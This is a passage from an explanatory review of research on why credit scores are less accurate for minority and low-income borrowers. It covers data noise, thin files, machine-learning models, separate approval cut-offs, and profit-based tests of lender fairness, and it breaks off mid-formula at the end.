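A lender can reduce approximation error by changing its model, but it needs different records to reduce data error. Lowering irreducible error requires a change in people's circumstances, such as steadier incomes.

### Better models help everyone, and the gap stays

Blattner and Nelson tested for approximation error by building their own default models from the files of 364,979 mortgage applicants. The logistic model used 35 hand-picked variables, while the random forest and boosted trees used 219. None included an existing credit score. Besides the separate models for each group mentioned earlier, they tried giving both groups equal weight in the training data. The table shows AUC on held-out applicants, with boosted trees representing the flexible models.

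| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Higher income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.086 |
| Logistic model | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 | 0.839 | 0.756 | 0.082 |
| Boosted trees | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| Boosted trees, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| Boosted trees, equal weights | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

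Neither change affects the gap much. A separate model for a small group could fail because it has less data to learn from, so Blattner and Nelson also cut the non-minority sample to the size of the minority one. Training on the smaller sample lowered the AUC for non-minority borrowers only from 0.887 to 0.884. More training data would therefore be unlikely to make separate models much more useful.

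The conclusion that modeling can't solve the problem applies to the gap between groups, not to accuracy itself. Boosted trees raise the AUC for minority applicants from 0.774 to 0.840, which is higher than VantageScore achieves for non-minority applicants. Some of that improvement may come from training the trees, unlike a general-purpose score, on mortgage applicants and on the exact outcome used in the test. Even so, a creditworthy minority applicant might care more about being ranked more accurately than about whether other people's rankings improved equally. Albanesi and Vamossy go further and argue that machine learning does help borrowers with poor data.

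### Thin files and damaged files

Credit scores are more accurate for people with fuller files. VantageScore has an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants are about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score is also less accurate for people with a serious past default (0.72) than for people with clean files (0.82), and minority applicants are over-represented among those with a default.

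Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of credit file. They called a file thin if it had fewer than nine lifetime accounts or less than ten years of history, and divided the thicker files by whether they included a mortgage. They then split each of these three categories into files with no past default, a mild one or a severe one. The average AUC across the nine types was 0.054 lower for minority applicants. Differences between the groups in how common each type was accounted for 0.025 of that, or 46%. The share was 53% for low-income applicants.

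This result is the basis for saying that sparse, short or damaged files explain about half the accuracy gap. A rough split based on the published figures attributes more of that half to damage than to thinness. Clean thin files are about as common among non-minority applicants (15%) as among minority applicants (14%), but thin files with a severe default make up 24% of minority applicants' files and 11% of non-minority applicants' files. Most of the 0.025 would remain if the two groups differed only in their default histories, but not if they differed only in the thickness of their files. The definition of thin is broad enough to include someone with eight accounts, so a finer division might give thinness a larger role.

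Sparse files and files with serious defaults need different remedies. More accounts would add information to a sparse file. A record of serious default is already informative, and more accounts would at best reduce its weight. The default may reflect a layoff or a medical bill rather than lasting unreliability, but in that case the missing information is the reason for the default.

Half the gap remains after this sorting, and most of that remainder is among people with clean files. In clean thin files, the AUC is 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. In thicker files with a severe default and no mortgage, it is almost the same for both groups (0.709 and 0.705). Scores are therefore particularly weak at predicting a minority applicant's first default.

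One possible reason for the accuracy gap is that the files omit loans from lenders that do not report to the main bureaus, such as payday lenders. When Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records from a specialist bureau, the gap stayed at 0.047. They could not rule out other missing data, such as bank transactions, as a cause.

The remaining explanation is irreducible error. Earlier research found that minority and low-income workers' earnings are more exposed to recessions, and a sudden loss of income is hard to predict from a credit file. Blattner and Nelson found that people in these groups were more likely to move from a clean file to a default. They call this evidence suggestive, and it is only that, because a group can default more often without its defaults being harder to predict.

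### What noise does to a lender's decision

A lender that knows a score is noisy should rely on it less. Suppose applicants' true creditworthiness has an average of zero and a variance of 1, with higher numbers meaning safer borrowers. The score equals true creditworthiness plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If both follow a bell curve, the lender's best estimate is the score multiplied by

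w = 1 / (1 + σ²)

The weight is 0.50 when σ = 1 and 0.17 when σ = 2.2, so two applicants who both score +2 get estimates of +1.0 and +0.34. If the lender requires an estimate of at least +0.5, it approves the applicant with the precise score and refuses the one with the noisy score, who would need to score about +2.9 to pass.

Noise helps applicants with bad scores because the lender gives noisy scores less weight. A score of −2 leads to an estimate of −1.0 when the score is precise and −0.34 when it is noisy. Whether a group gains or loses overall from noise depends on where the lender sets its cut-off.

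| Share of the group approved | No noise | σ = 1 | σ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off (+0.5) | 31% | 24% | 11% |
| Lenient cut-off (−0.5) | 69% | 76% | 89% |

Noise in credit data pulls every applicant's estimated creditworthiness toward the group average. This reduces approvals when the average is below the lender's cut-off and increases them when it is above, including approvals of some people whom a better-informed lender would refuse. In Blattner and Nelson's data, lenders approve only 37% of minority applicants, which suggests that the average minority applicant is below the cut-off, so noise should reduce the group's approvals.

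This argument assumes that the lender discounts noisy scores. Blattner and Nelson assume that the lender knows either how precise each score is, or the applicant's group and how precision differs between groups. The law forbids lenders to act on race, but they can see that a file is thin. A lender that took every score at face value and required a score of +1 from everyone would approve 24% of the group with σ = 1 and 34% of the group with σ = 2.2. The second group's approved borrowers would be riskier on average, so the lender would have a reason to discount noisy scores.

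### Estimating the noise from bank examinations

To learn how noise affects actual approvals, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how much lenders find out from other sources, such as the size of the down payment or a conversation with the applicant. They could not see that information, so they inferred its value by comparing the average approved borrower with the borrower the lender only just approved.

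If lenders knew nothing about applicants, borrowers who barely qualified would be no riskier than any others. The more lenders know, the better they sort applicants by risk, and the riskier the borrowers who barely qualify are compared with the average borrower. For a given approval rate, the difference between the default rate of borrowers who barely qualify and the average default rate of all borrowers therefore measures how well informed lenders are.

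No file shows who barely qualified for a loan, so Blattner and Nelson used the timing of bank exams under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977. In these exams, regulators check whether banks serve low- and moderate-income areas, and a poor result can block a merger or a new branch. The exams take place every two or five years, depending on the bank's size, and banks lend more in those areas shortly beforehand. Blattner and Nelson compared banks with an upcoming exam to other banks in the same place at the same time. If a bank makes 10 extra loans before its exam and has 3 extra defaults, the default rate among the people who barely qualified is 30%.

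Among minority borrowers refinancing a mortgage, the estimated rate was 6.9% for marginal borrowers and 5.5% for the average borrower. Among non-minority borrowers, the figures were 6.3% and 4.2%. The two groups' marginal borrowers were about equally risky, which gives no sign that loan officers held minority applicants to a higher standard. But the marginal rates have standard errors of 2.6 and 1.8 points, about as large as the differences being measured, or larger. The estimate for low-income borrowers, 13.8%, has a standard error of 7.9 points.

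Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants. Noise flattens the relation between scores and defaults, so they inferred the amount of noise from the slope of defaults on scores and the slope of scores on defaults.

The worked example uses the same ratio but exaggerates the effect, because in the estimated model true risk varies far more than the noise does. If the lender had only the credit score, it would give the score a weight of about 0.98 for non-minority applicants and 0.87 for minority applicants, whose scores are noisier but still highly informative.

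For low-income applicants, the standard deviation of the noise is only about 1.2 times that for others, even though their AUC gap is larger. True risk varies much less within the low-income group. Even a precise score ranks people less accurately when their risks are similar, so a low AUC doesn't prove that the score is noisy.

### What equally precise scores would change

Blattner and Nelson then simulated lenders that compete until they break even. They made the scores of minority and low-income applicants as precise as everyone else's, without changing the groups' true risk. The table also gives the rates of mistaken refusal and mistaken approval, judged against the decisions of a lender that knew each applicant's exact default probability.

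| Group | Approved | Mistaken refusals | Mistaken approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 54.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Minority | 37.4% | 9.7% | 14.1% |
| Minority, equal precision | 45.4% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| Higher income | 53.5% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Low income | 35.7% | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| Low income, equal precision | 36.5% | 8.6% | 5.5% |

The approval gap for minority applicants falls from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.69 to 0.83. Both kinds of error also become less common. It is unusual in this field for a change to increase approvals and reduce errors, because most proposals improve one at the expense of the other.

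For low-income applicants, the approval gap falls by less than a percentage point and mistaken refusals become more common. The abstract's claim that equal precision would cut disparities by about half therefore holds only for minority applicants.

The halving is also the most that better records could achieve, because the simulation removes the whole difference in noise, whatever its source. No one has shown how to make the scores equally precise. Differences in the files account for only about half the accuracy gap, past defaults make up much of that half, and some of the rest may be irreducible.

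In another simulation, Blattner and Nelson had lenders decide using only the credit score. Mistaken refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants, but by less than a percentage point for everyone else. The other information that mortgage lenders collect evidently makes up for part of the score's weakness, and a lender that stopped collecting it to speed up decisions would lose that benefit.

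The model covers approvals but not interest rates, so it can't show whether better data would narrow the gap in rates. More precise scores would raise some borrowers' rates, as better models would.

### People with no score at all

Everyone in Blattner and Nelson's main sample had a credit score when they applied, so the study's accuracy figures exclude the people lenders know least about. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million American adults, or 11%, had no credit record in 2010. Kambara and Luce (2025) cut that figure to 13.5 million in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*. The earlier data had omitted records that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so people with such records were counted as having none. A smaller correction raised the count by adding people whose files show only applications for credit.

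| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

Most people affected by the correction turned out to have a credit record, but one too sparse or too old to produce a score. The correction therefore changed the share of adults without a score in 2010 only slightly, from 19.3% to 18.5%. By 2020 that share had fallen to 12.5%, with about 7 million adults having no record and another 25 million having a record but no score. The correction doesn't break the figures down by race or income, so it can't show whether the decline reached the groups with the thinnest files.

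The number of adults without a score also depends on the scoring model. The CFPB used one that requires a fairly full record. The claimed coverage of VantageScore 4.0 is 94% of adults, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time*, which would leave 6% without a score. A looser requirement lets a model score more people without giving the lender more information about them, so the newly scored are likely to have some of the noisiest scores.

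### How a thin file keeps itself thin

A person builds a credit file mainly by borrowing and repaying. If lenders refuse someone, that person has no loan to repay, so the next lender sees the same thin file and has the same reason to refuse. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", a term taken from economists who argued that a spell of high unemployment can permanently raise unemployment.

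A thin file can keep a creditworthy applicant from getting the loans that would add to it. Suppose an applicant is one unit more creditworthy than average, and the file contains a single piece of evidence with a noise of 2.2. The lender's estimate would average +0.17, well short of a +0.5 cut-off. With four more independent pieces of evidence of the same quality, the average estimate would rise to +0.51, just above the cut-off. An equally reliable applicant who never gets the first loan stays at +0.17. Real payments by the same person are not fully independent, so it would take more than five of them to reach the cut-off.

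One late payment from years ago can also do outsized damage when a borrower's credit file contains little else, as Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) explains.

Blattner and Nelson inferred the loop from their results and did not follow refused applicants to see whether their files stayed thin. Immigrants provide a more direct test, because they start with an empty American file whatever their age or credit record at home. Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025) found that immigrants' scores were 20 to 35 points higher than other people's when they first entered the credit market. But immigrants got credit later, and their average card limits were lower for up to a decade. They were also less likely to have car loans and mortgages into their forties. Some immigrants may want less credit or expect to leave, so their empty files may not explain the whole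 delay. However, their higher scores make poor repayment an unlikely explanation.

Some people without a credit history do get the loans they need to build one, as the falling number of people without scores shows. Blattner told Stanford HAI that a bank could "give loans to people and see who pays", as some online lenders already do. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023) describes how American lenders voluntarily send the credit bureaus their customers' repayment records each month. A lender that makes these first loans therefore bears the losses from defaults, while its competitors can see who repaid and offer them better terms. This gives each lender a reason to let others lend first.

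Reliable borrowers would have an even harder time in countries where credit bureaus record only missed payments, because someone who has repaid ten loans on time can look the same as someone who has never borrowed. Gibbs and colleagues note that such bureaus have existed in various places and periods.

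## The case that better models narrow gaps

Lenders may be able to identify more reliable borrowers with short credit files by making better use of what those files already contain. Albanesi and Vamossy argue that a widely used credit score ranks many young, low-income and minority borrowers too low, and that a machine-learning model using the same kind of information would rank them higher. They present this as a challenge to Blattner and Nelson, who concluded that better modeling leaves the accuracy gap in place, and to Fuster and colleagues, who found that Black and Hispanic borrowers gained less from a flexible model. The evidence that the score underuses the available information is strong, but machine learning is less clearly the remedy, because a plain logistic model achieves most of the same improvement in ranking.

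### People in the wrong risk band

A model combining a neural network and boosted trees had an average AUC of 0.906 on files from the credit bureau Experian, compared with 0.856 for a commercial credit score. Unlike the model, the credit score became less accurate after the financial crisis.

The credit industry sorts scores into five bands, from deep subprime (below 500) to super prime (above 780). Albanesi and Vamossy ranked the same people by the model's predictions and divided that ranking into five bands of the same sizes as the industry's. About 41% of people changed band.

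A lender that relied on credit scores alone would have treated some borrowers with very different default risks alike. In the subprime band, with scores from 500 to 600, 44% of borrowers defaulted. The model moved 22% of the band up to near prime, and only 17% of those borrowers defaulted. It moved another 15% down to deep subprime, and 92% of those borrowers defaulted.

The default rates are better evidence than the 41% figure, because a borrower near the edge of a band can change bands by moving only a few places. The near-prime band holds 14% of borrowers, and its small size helps explain why 70% of near-prime borrowers moved out of it.

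### Less weight on the length of a file

Albanesi and Vamossy think the score penalizes people for having short files and for seeking credit. To compare the two, they used SHAP values, which measure how much each variable contributed to a model's prediction. The table compares the results with the weights that scoring firms advertise.

| Factor | Conventional score | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | 33% |
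| Amounts owed | 30% | 49% |
| Length of credit history | 15% | 8% |
| Mix of credit types | 10% | 5% |
| New credit and applications | 10% | 5% |

The last three factors in the table all count against, for example, a 24-year-old who has had one credit card for two years, owes little on it and has recently applied for a car loan. Those factors make up 35% of the conventional score but only 18% of the new model. The low balance helps the applicant, and the new model gives it more weight.

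The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is rough because one column contains measured shares, the other comes from marketing material, and scoring firms don't disclose which variables belong to each factor. The new model weights each factor similarly across demographic groups, so its advantage doesn't come from applying different rules to different people.

### Which borrowers move up the ranking

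The next table combines the study's regression estimates to show how many percentiles people moved when the model replaced the score. One percentile is about 5.5 points on the score. "Low income" means the bottom fifth by estimated income, and "minority area" means a ZIP code where more than half the residents are Black or Hispanic.

| Group | Repaid: group | Repaid: everyone else | Defaulted: group | Defaulted: everyone else |
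|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | +6.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Under 30 | +2.8 | +0.5 | −1.8 | −5.1 |
| Minority area | +2.5 | +0.6 | −3.5 | −4.5 |

Borrowers who repaid gained in all three groups, and those with low incomes gained most, by the equivalent of about 33 points. Low-income defaulters fell less than one percentile from their old rank. The 7-percentile loss reported in the paper is relative to low-income borrowers who repaid.

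Albanesi and Vamossy attribute the low-income gain to better separation of good and bad risks within the group. The model does separate them better, but it also ranks the whole group higher. Low-income borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted both rose about 6 percentiles relative to everyone else, which suggests that the credit score had ranked the group too low.

Borrowers in these groups who already had prime scores did not gain on average. Non-prime borrowers overall rose by about 3 percentiles and prime borrowers fell by about 2. Re-ranking alone would produce part of that pattern, because people near the bottom of one ranking have more room to rise in another, and people near the top have more room to fall.

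The result for race is the least secure, because the main sample uses the racial makeup of borrowers' ZIP codes in place of their own race. Many Black and Hispanic Americans live outside majority-minority ZIP codes, and many White Americans live in them. *A Machine Learning Approach to Credit Allocation* (Vamossy, 2020) cites earlier research in which the average score gap between Black and White borrowers was 28.4 points using recorded race but 15.1 points using location.

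Albanesi and Vamossy also matched some of the files to mortgage records that state the borrower's race. In that sample, the result for minorities reversed. Black and Hispanic borrowers fell by about 1 percentile relative to other mortgage holders, even if they repaid, while young and low-income borrowers still gained relative to others. Mortgage holders as a whole fell by about 5 percentiles. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this to the new model giving less weight to credit mix, which a mortgage improves. They also suggest that past housing discrimination has made minority borrowers with mortgages an especially select group. That may be right, but the study still shows no gain for minorities in the one sample that records race directly.

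### Accuracy on short and damaged files

The results for accuracy favor the new model more consistently. The table shows AUC for each group.

| Group | Conventional score | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Other incomes | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Minority area | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other areas | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The income gap in AUC falls from 0.132 to 0.053, and the gap between minority and other areas falls from 0.062 to 0.029. The age gap narrows only slightly, from 0.041 to 0.032.

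To find out why, Albanesi and Vamossy divided borrowers by the quality of their files. They called a file thin if it covered less than ten years or fewer than three types of credit. 93% of low-income borrowers had a thin file, compared with 39% of everyone else. The conventional score was much less accurate for thin files and for people with missed payments, as VantageScore was in Blattner and Nelson's data. These differences were minimal for the new model.

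They then asked how accurate each method would be if a disadvantaged group had the same mix of thin and thick files as other borrowers. For low-income borrowers, the score's AUC would rise by 0.040, while the model's would fall by 0.005. For minority areas, the score's AUC would rise by 0.019 and the model's by 0.004. This implies that much of the problem lay in how the score used thin files, because if the files contained too little information, the model should have been less accurate on them too.

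One objection is that Albanesi and Vamossy's data include people who are already in default. Most of them stay in default from one quarter to the next, so their outcomes are easy to predict. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, point out that professional modelers normally exclude them. Including them probably makes both methods look more accurate, but it doesn't seem to explain the model's advantage. In the earlier version of the work in Vamossy's dissertation, the model's lead in AUC averaged between 0.02 and 0.03, with or without borrowers who were behind on their payments.

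### A scorecard built on the same data

Albanesi and Vamossy's comparison with the commercial score doesn't isolate the effect of machine learning, because the two models also differ in training data and design. The score's makers may require that certain changes in a credit file always move the score in the expected direction, so that it makes sense to consumers. Albanesi and Vamossy imposed no such rules and refitted their model every quarter. They acknowledge that they don't know which variables or time period the score's designers used.

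Vamossy's dissertation used the same Experian panel for a cleaner test, comparing a neural network with a logistic model fitted to the same files. The table shows the share of each group that defaulted, the average predictions, and the share a lender would approve if it accepted everyone with a default probability below 50%. Vamossy estimated each person's chance of being Black from ZIP code and age.

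| Group | Defaulted | Predicted: logistic → network | Approved: logistic → network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger (about 30 or under) | 43.6% | 41.9% → 43.4% | 62.1% → 59.7% |
| Older | 32.2% | 32.4% → 31.8% | 70.8% → 70.7% |
| At least 25% likely to be Black | 54.3% | 50.1% → 50.9% | 49.9% → 48.5% |
| Less than 25% likely | 31.5% | 31.9% → 31.6% | 72.0% → 71.6% |

The flexible model widened the approval gaps relative to this baseline, from 8.7 to 11.0 percentage points by age and from 22.1 to 23.1 points by likely race. The logistic model had underestimated how often young people would default, and the flexible model largely corrected this error. But it also increased the share of young people who were refused even though they would have repaid, from 5.6% to 6.4%.

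In the same dissertation, young borrowers who repaid had an average percentile rank of 50.0 under the commercial score, 53.0 under the logistic model and 53.2 under the network. For borrowers who repaid and were at least 25% likely to be Black, the ranks were 57.2, 57.6 and 57.8. The logistic model achieved nearly all of the network's gain over the commercial score for young borrowers, and most of the smaller gain for the second group. This fits the explanation based on weights, because a scorecard can also put less weight on length of history.

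The dissertation's results still partly support the case for flexible models. Its neural network raised the share of correct decisions by 1.0 percentage points for borrowers at least 25% likely to be Black and 0.6 for others, and by 0.8 for young borrowers and 0.5 for older ones. A model can therefore improve accuracy more for a disadvantaged group and still approve fewer of its members. However, the dissertation isn't an exact check on the 2024 study, because it used a neural network without the boosted trees, and about 35% of its borrowers defaulted, compared with 18.4% in the 2024 study.

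The British study by Bono and colleagues, which also used a logistic baseline, is evidence that flexible models don't systematically widen gaps in accuracy and error rates, but it doesn't show that these models narrow them.

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, tested four models on US mortgage applications to see whether large prediction errors were concentrated in particular racial groups. Tree-based models offered a better combination of accuracy and fairness than logistic regression, but all four models failed the fairness test. Mortgage application records show whether the lender approved a loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. A model that predicts denials well may be reproducing lenders' past decisions, so this result is weak evidence about who would get credit under a better model of default.

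### From a better rank to an actual loan

To estimate how a change of credit score band might affect borrowers, Albanesi and Vamossy compared how lenders treated people in each band, adjusting for age and location. Among credit card applicants, 17% of those with subprime scores soon opened a card, compared with 30% of those with near-prime scores. Average card limits were $7,730 in the subprime band and $19,760 in the near-prime band.

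A subprime borrower whom the model places in the near-prime band could therefore benefit substantially. But the average gain for borrowers in minority areas who repaid was 2.5 percentiles, or about 14 points, while the subprime band spans 100 points. Most of the benefit would go to people whose scores rose a lot or were already close to a cut-off.

These figures also depend on lenders treating a near-prime rank from the new model as they treat a near-prime score today. If every lender adopted the model, they would probably change their cut-offs and credit limits. The data contain no interest rates, so the study can't show whether the price gap would narrow.

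### Separate cut-offs for lower-income areas

Meursault and colleagues reach a more modest conclusion about better models and propose a second change alongside them. They used Equifax credit files from 2000 to 2021 to compare a logistic model with boosted trees. They looked at the low- and moderate-income neighborhoods covered by the Community Reinvestment Act, where the median income is below 80% of the median for the metropolitan area, or for the state if the neighborhood is outside a metropolitan area.

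Boosted trees predicted default better in both lower-income and better-off neighborhoods, but a gap remained. Under a single cut-off in the latest period, 91% of people in better-off neighborhoods who would repay qualified for a loan, compared with 85% in lower-income ones. A revised version of *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* likewise concludes that machine learning alone identifies more creditworthy people in every group but remains more accurate for the majority.

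The proposed remedy lowers the cut-off in lower-income neighborhoods until borrowers who repay have the same chance of approval everywhere, which is a form of balance. Approvals in better-off neighborhoods don't change.

Lenders would object to a lower cut-off for poorer neighborhoods because of its effect on profit. Meursault and colleagues assume that a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs four. Lending to someone with default probability p yields an expected (1 − p) − 4p, which is positive only when p is below 20%. If the scores are calibrated and the lender starts at that limit, lowering the cut-off means accepting people in poorer neighborhoods whose risk is above 20% while refusing equally risky people elsewhere.

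In the simulation, switching from the logistic model to boosted trees raised the lender's profit by about 1%. Completely closing the approval gap for reliable borrowers under boosted trees then lowered profit by about 0.6%. A lender that made both changes would still earn more profit than with the logistic model, and the gap would fall from 7 percentage points to zero. The study uses profit to score the models, not to estimate a lender's earnings, and it assumes that people would repay a new loan as they repaid their existing debts.

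Some borrowers would be worse off. The share of people in lower-income neighborhoods who received a loan and then defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. Fuster and colleagues count anyone whose estimated risk falls as a winner, but Meursault and colleagues count these defaulters as losers because default damages their credit and can lead to debt collection. A lender could limit the harm by moving the cut-off only part of the way, but part of the gap would remain.

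Purdue University's *Making AI credit decisions fairer without sacrificing performance* reports that separate cut-offs reduced disparities by about 31% even when the lender put performance first. Vamossy instead tried to reduce disparities during training, by requiring the neural network to wrongly refuse no larger a share of either age group than the logistic model did. The share of young people wrongly refused fell from 6.4% to 5.1%, below the logistic model's 5.6%, and the network remained slightly more accurate than that model.

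Meursault and colleagues leave open whether American law allows separate cut-offs by neighborhood, since location can act as a proxy for race. In 2022 they suggested testing the idea through special purpose credit programs, which fair-lending law allows as an exception so that lenders can extend credit to people who would otherwise be unlikely to get it. A lender needs a written plan showing why the program is needed and whom it will serve.

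## The case that scores understate differences in repayment

Some researchers have found that Black and low-income borrowers default more often than other people with the same credit score. This suggests that scores understate the differences in repayment between groups, and that a more accurate model could widen the gaps between them. Albanesi and Vamossy, by contrast, argue that credit scores rank many minority and low-income borrowers too low.

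The Federal Reserve reported this pattern in 2007, as did the economists Robert Avery, Kenneth Brevoort and Glenn Canner in 2009. According to Bakker and colleagues, the Fed took about 200,000 credit reports from 2003 and checked 18 months later who had fallen behind on payments. Black people had fallen behind more often than White people who started with the same score. The Fed had to infer race partly from Social Security records and partly from the makeup of people's ZIP codes.

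### Same score, different default rates

Bakker and colleagues repeated the test with much better records. They linked credit files to census and tax data for over 25 million Americans, mostly born between 1978 and 1985. Census forms provided each person's self-reported race, and tax returns provided their parents' income. They tested VantageScore 4.0, a newer version of the score in Blattner and Nelson's study.

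The researchers took each person's score in 2016 and checked whether they fell 90 or more days behind on anything by 2020, including phone and medical bills that had gone to a debt collector. The table shows the results for people with a score of 650.

| Group | Defaulted within four years |
|---|---|
| Asian | 39% |
| White | 47% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 51% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| Black | 61% |
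| Parents in the top fifth by income | 43% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth by income | 54% |

Black borrowers with this score were about 30% more likely to default than White borrowers. They also defaulted more at other scores, and the pattern held among people with no late payments on file in 2016. The difference is largest for people in their early to mid-twenties, whose missed payments are only starting to show up in their files. It shrinks by age 30 but never disappears. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if scores also reflected what race predicts about default, the average score gap between Black and White Americans would grow from 100 points to about 130.

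VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) uses the same test, and the company has since reported that version 4.0 passes. Bakker and colleagues could reproduce that result only when they inferred race from ZIP codes, as the company had done.

A fairer objection is that the test judges the score against an outcome it wasn't built to predict. VantageScore 4.0 predicts late payment on credit accounts over two years and leaves out medical debts, whereas the test covers four years and includes unpaid bills of all kinds. The researchers fitted their own model to the four-year outcome and found much the same pattern. Using other definitions of lateness and other follow-up periods also made little difference. The problem therefore seems to come from the contents of credit files rather than one company's formula. But the researchers used a simple logistic model with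 the score and a few debt balances as inputs, so their results can't show how much better a flexible model would predict the outcome from the full file.

Bogan (2025), in *Discussant Comments*, asked whether the roughly 10% of people without credit files come mostly from low-income and minority groups, which could bias the comparison. They do not seem to, since by age 30, 94% of Black people and 93% of people from the poorest fifth of families have a file, compared with 91% of people overall.

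Those figures are also hard to reconcile with the view that thin files explain most of the gap. Black 30-year-olds have an average of 10 accounts, and White 30-year-olds have 11. When Bakker and colleagues reweighted Black people's credit files to resemble White people's, the type and age of the first account explained 1% of the gap in scores in early adulthood, while late payments and defaults explained 65%.

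### Where the missed payments come from

At age 30, 73% of Black Americans have fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment in the previous four years, compared with 50% of Hispanic, 36% of White and 20% of Asian Americans. The figure is 62% for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income and 20% for those with parents in the top fifth. The most common of these early defaults are on phone, television and utility bills, followed by medical bills, and only a minority are on loans.

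Income explains only a small part of the Black–White gap in default rates. Each additional income percentile is associated with a default rate 0.35 percentage points lower. Black and White people in their twenties are about 16 income percentiles apart, so income would produce a gap of about 5.5 points, or 15% of the actual 37-point gap. Tracking each person's income year by year raises the share explained to 19%. Adding wealth raises it to 33%, although only about 7,200 people had wealth data. Among people with the same credit score, average income explains about 10% of the Black–White difference in repayment.

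Bogan suggests that unequal income swings could cause the miscalibration. The 37-point gap shrinks only to 36 points among people whose income hardly changed from one year to the next, which counts against large annual swings as the main cause. But tax records don't show income changes within a year. Someone whose hours vary from week to week can miss a phone bill and still report a steady annual income.

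Help between friends and relatives may matter too. Bakker and colleagues surveyed about 700 Black and White adults in their twenties. Black respondents gave money to friends and relatives more often and said they could borrow less from them. Adjusting for these differences and for how often people were asked for help removed most of the racial gap in missed payments. But people in struggling families may both get more requests and miss more payments, so the requests may not cause the missed payments.

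The strongest causal evidence concerns where people grew up. Children who moved to a county where people default less defaulted less as adults, and the effect grew with each year of childhood they spent there. Moves after about age 25 made no difference. Comparing siblings who were different ages when the family moved gave nearly the same result, so the effect is less likely to be due to more careful families choosing better places. Childhood exposure accounts for about half of the differences in repayment between hometowns, and at most about a tenth of that effect works through higher adult income. The evidence that childhood places also affect the racial gap in repayment is more tentative.

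### Why default rates mislead

Lenders can add their own information to a credit score, so a miscalibrated score does not necessarily produce miscalibrated loans. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tested actual loans at a large American online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The data covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and included every variable the platform's model had used. The loans were unsecured and averaged about $9,400, at an interest rate of 19.6%. The platform had inferred race with BISG and sex from first names.

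On the platform, 13.4% of Black borrowers and 10.7% of White borrowers defaulted. These default rates can't show that the platform was more lenient with Black applicants.

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact risk of default and approves everyone below 10%. Half of group A's borrowers have a risk of 2% and the other half 8%, so 5% of the group defaults. In group B, a quarter have a risk of 2% and the rest 8%, so 6.5% default. The lender used the same rule for both groups, but group B's default rate is higher because a larger share of its borrowers are near the limit.

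The comparison can even suggest that the wrong group faces the stricter limit. Suppose the lender keeps the 10% limit on default risk for group A but sets a 6% limit for group B. If every borrower in group A has a 2% risk and every borrower in group B has a 5% risk, group B will have the higher default rate despite its stricter limit.

A lender's leniency affects applicants at the margin, who only just qualify, but an average default rate also includes everyone who qualified easily. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Blattner and Nelson dealt with it by estimating the default rate of borrowers who barely qualified for a mortgage, but their estimates had wide margins of error.

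### Testing a lender by its profits

Coots and colleagues compared profits instead, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. A lender that prices loans correctly charges riskier borrowers just enough extra to cover their defaults, so it should earn the same return on every group. If it earns less on one group, it has charged that group too little for its risk.

For example, a lender that makes one-year loans, recovers nothing from defaulters and wants to earn 8% must charge 13.7% to someone with a 5% risk of default and 27.1% to someone with a 15% risk. Its expected return is 8% in both cases, even though the second borrower is three times as likely to default. If the lender underestimates the second borrower's risk as 13%, it will charge 24.1% and earn 5.5% on average.

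For real loans with monthly payments, the equivalent measure is the internal rate of return, the annual discount rate at which the payments are worth what the lender paid out. Coots and colleagues pooled the payments within each group and calculated one rate for each group.

| Group | Defaulted | Average interest rate | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
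| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

The platform charged Black borrowers 0.8 percentage points more interest than White borrowers, a disadvantage by the usual measure. But the extra interest didn't cover the losses from their additional defaults, so Black borrowers got the better deal relative to risk. Women got a worse deal than men by the same standard, because they paid almost the same rate despite defaulting less.

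### Other explanations for the difference in profit

Lenders may want a higher return on riskier loans, as compensation for uncertainty. This platform did, and it set its target return according to the share of each loan it expected to lose:

expected loss = (1/P₀) × Σ f(t) × (Pₜ − Rₜ)

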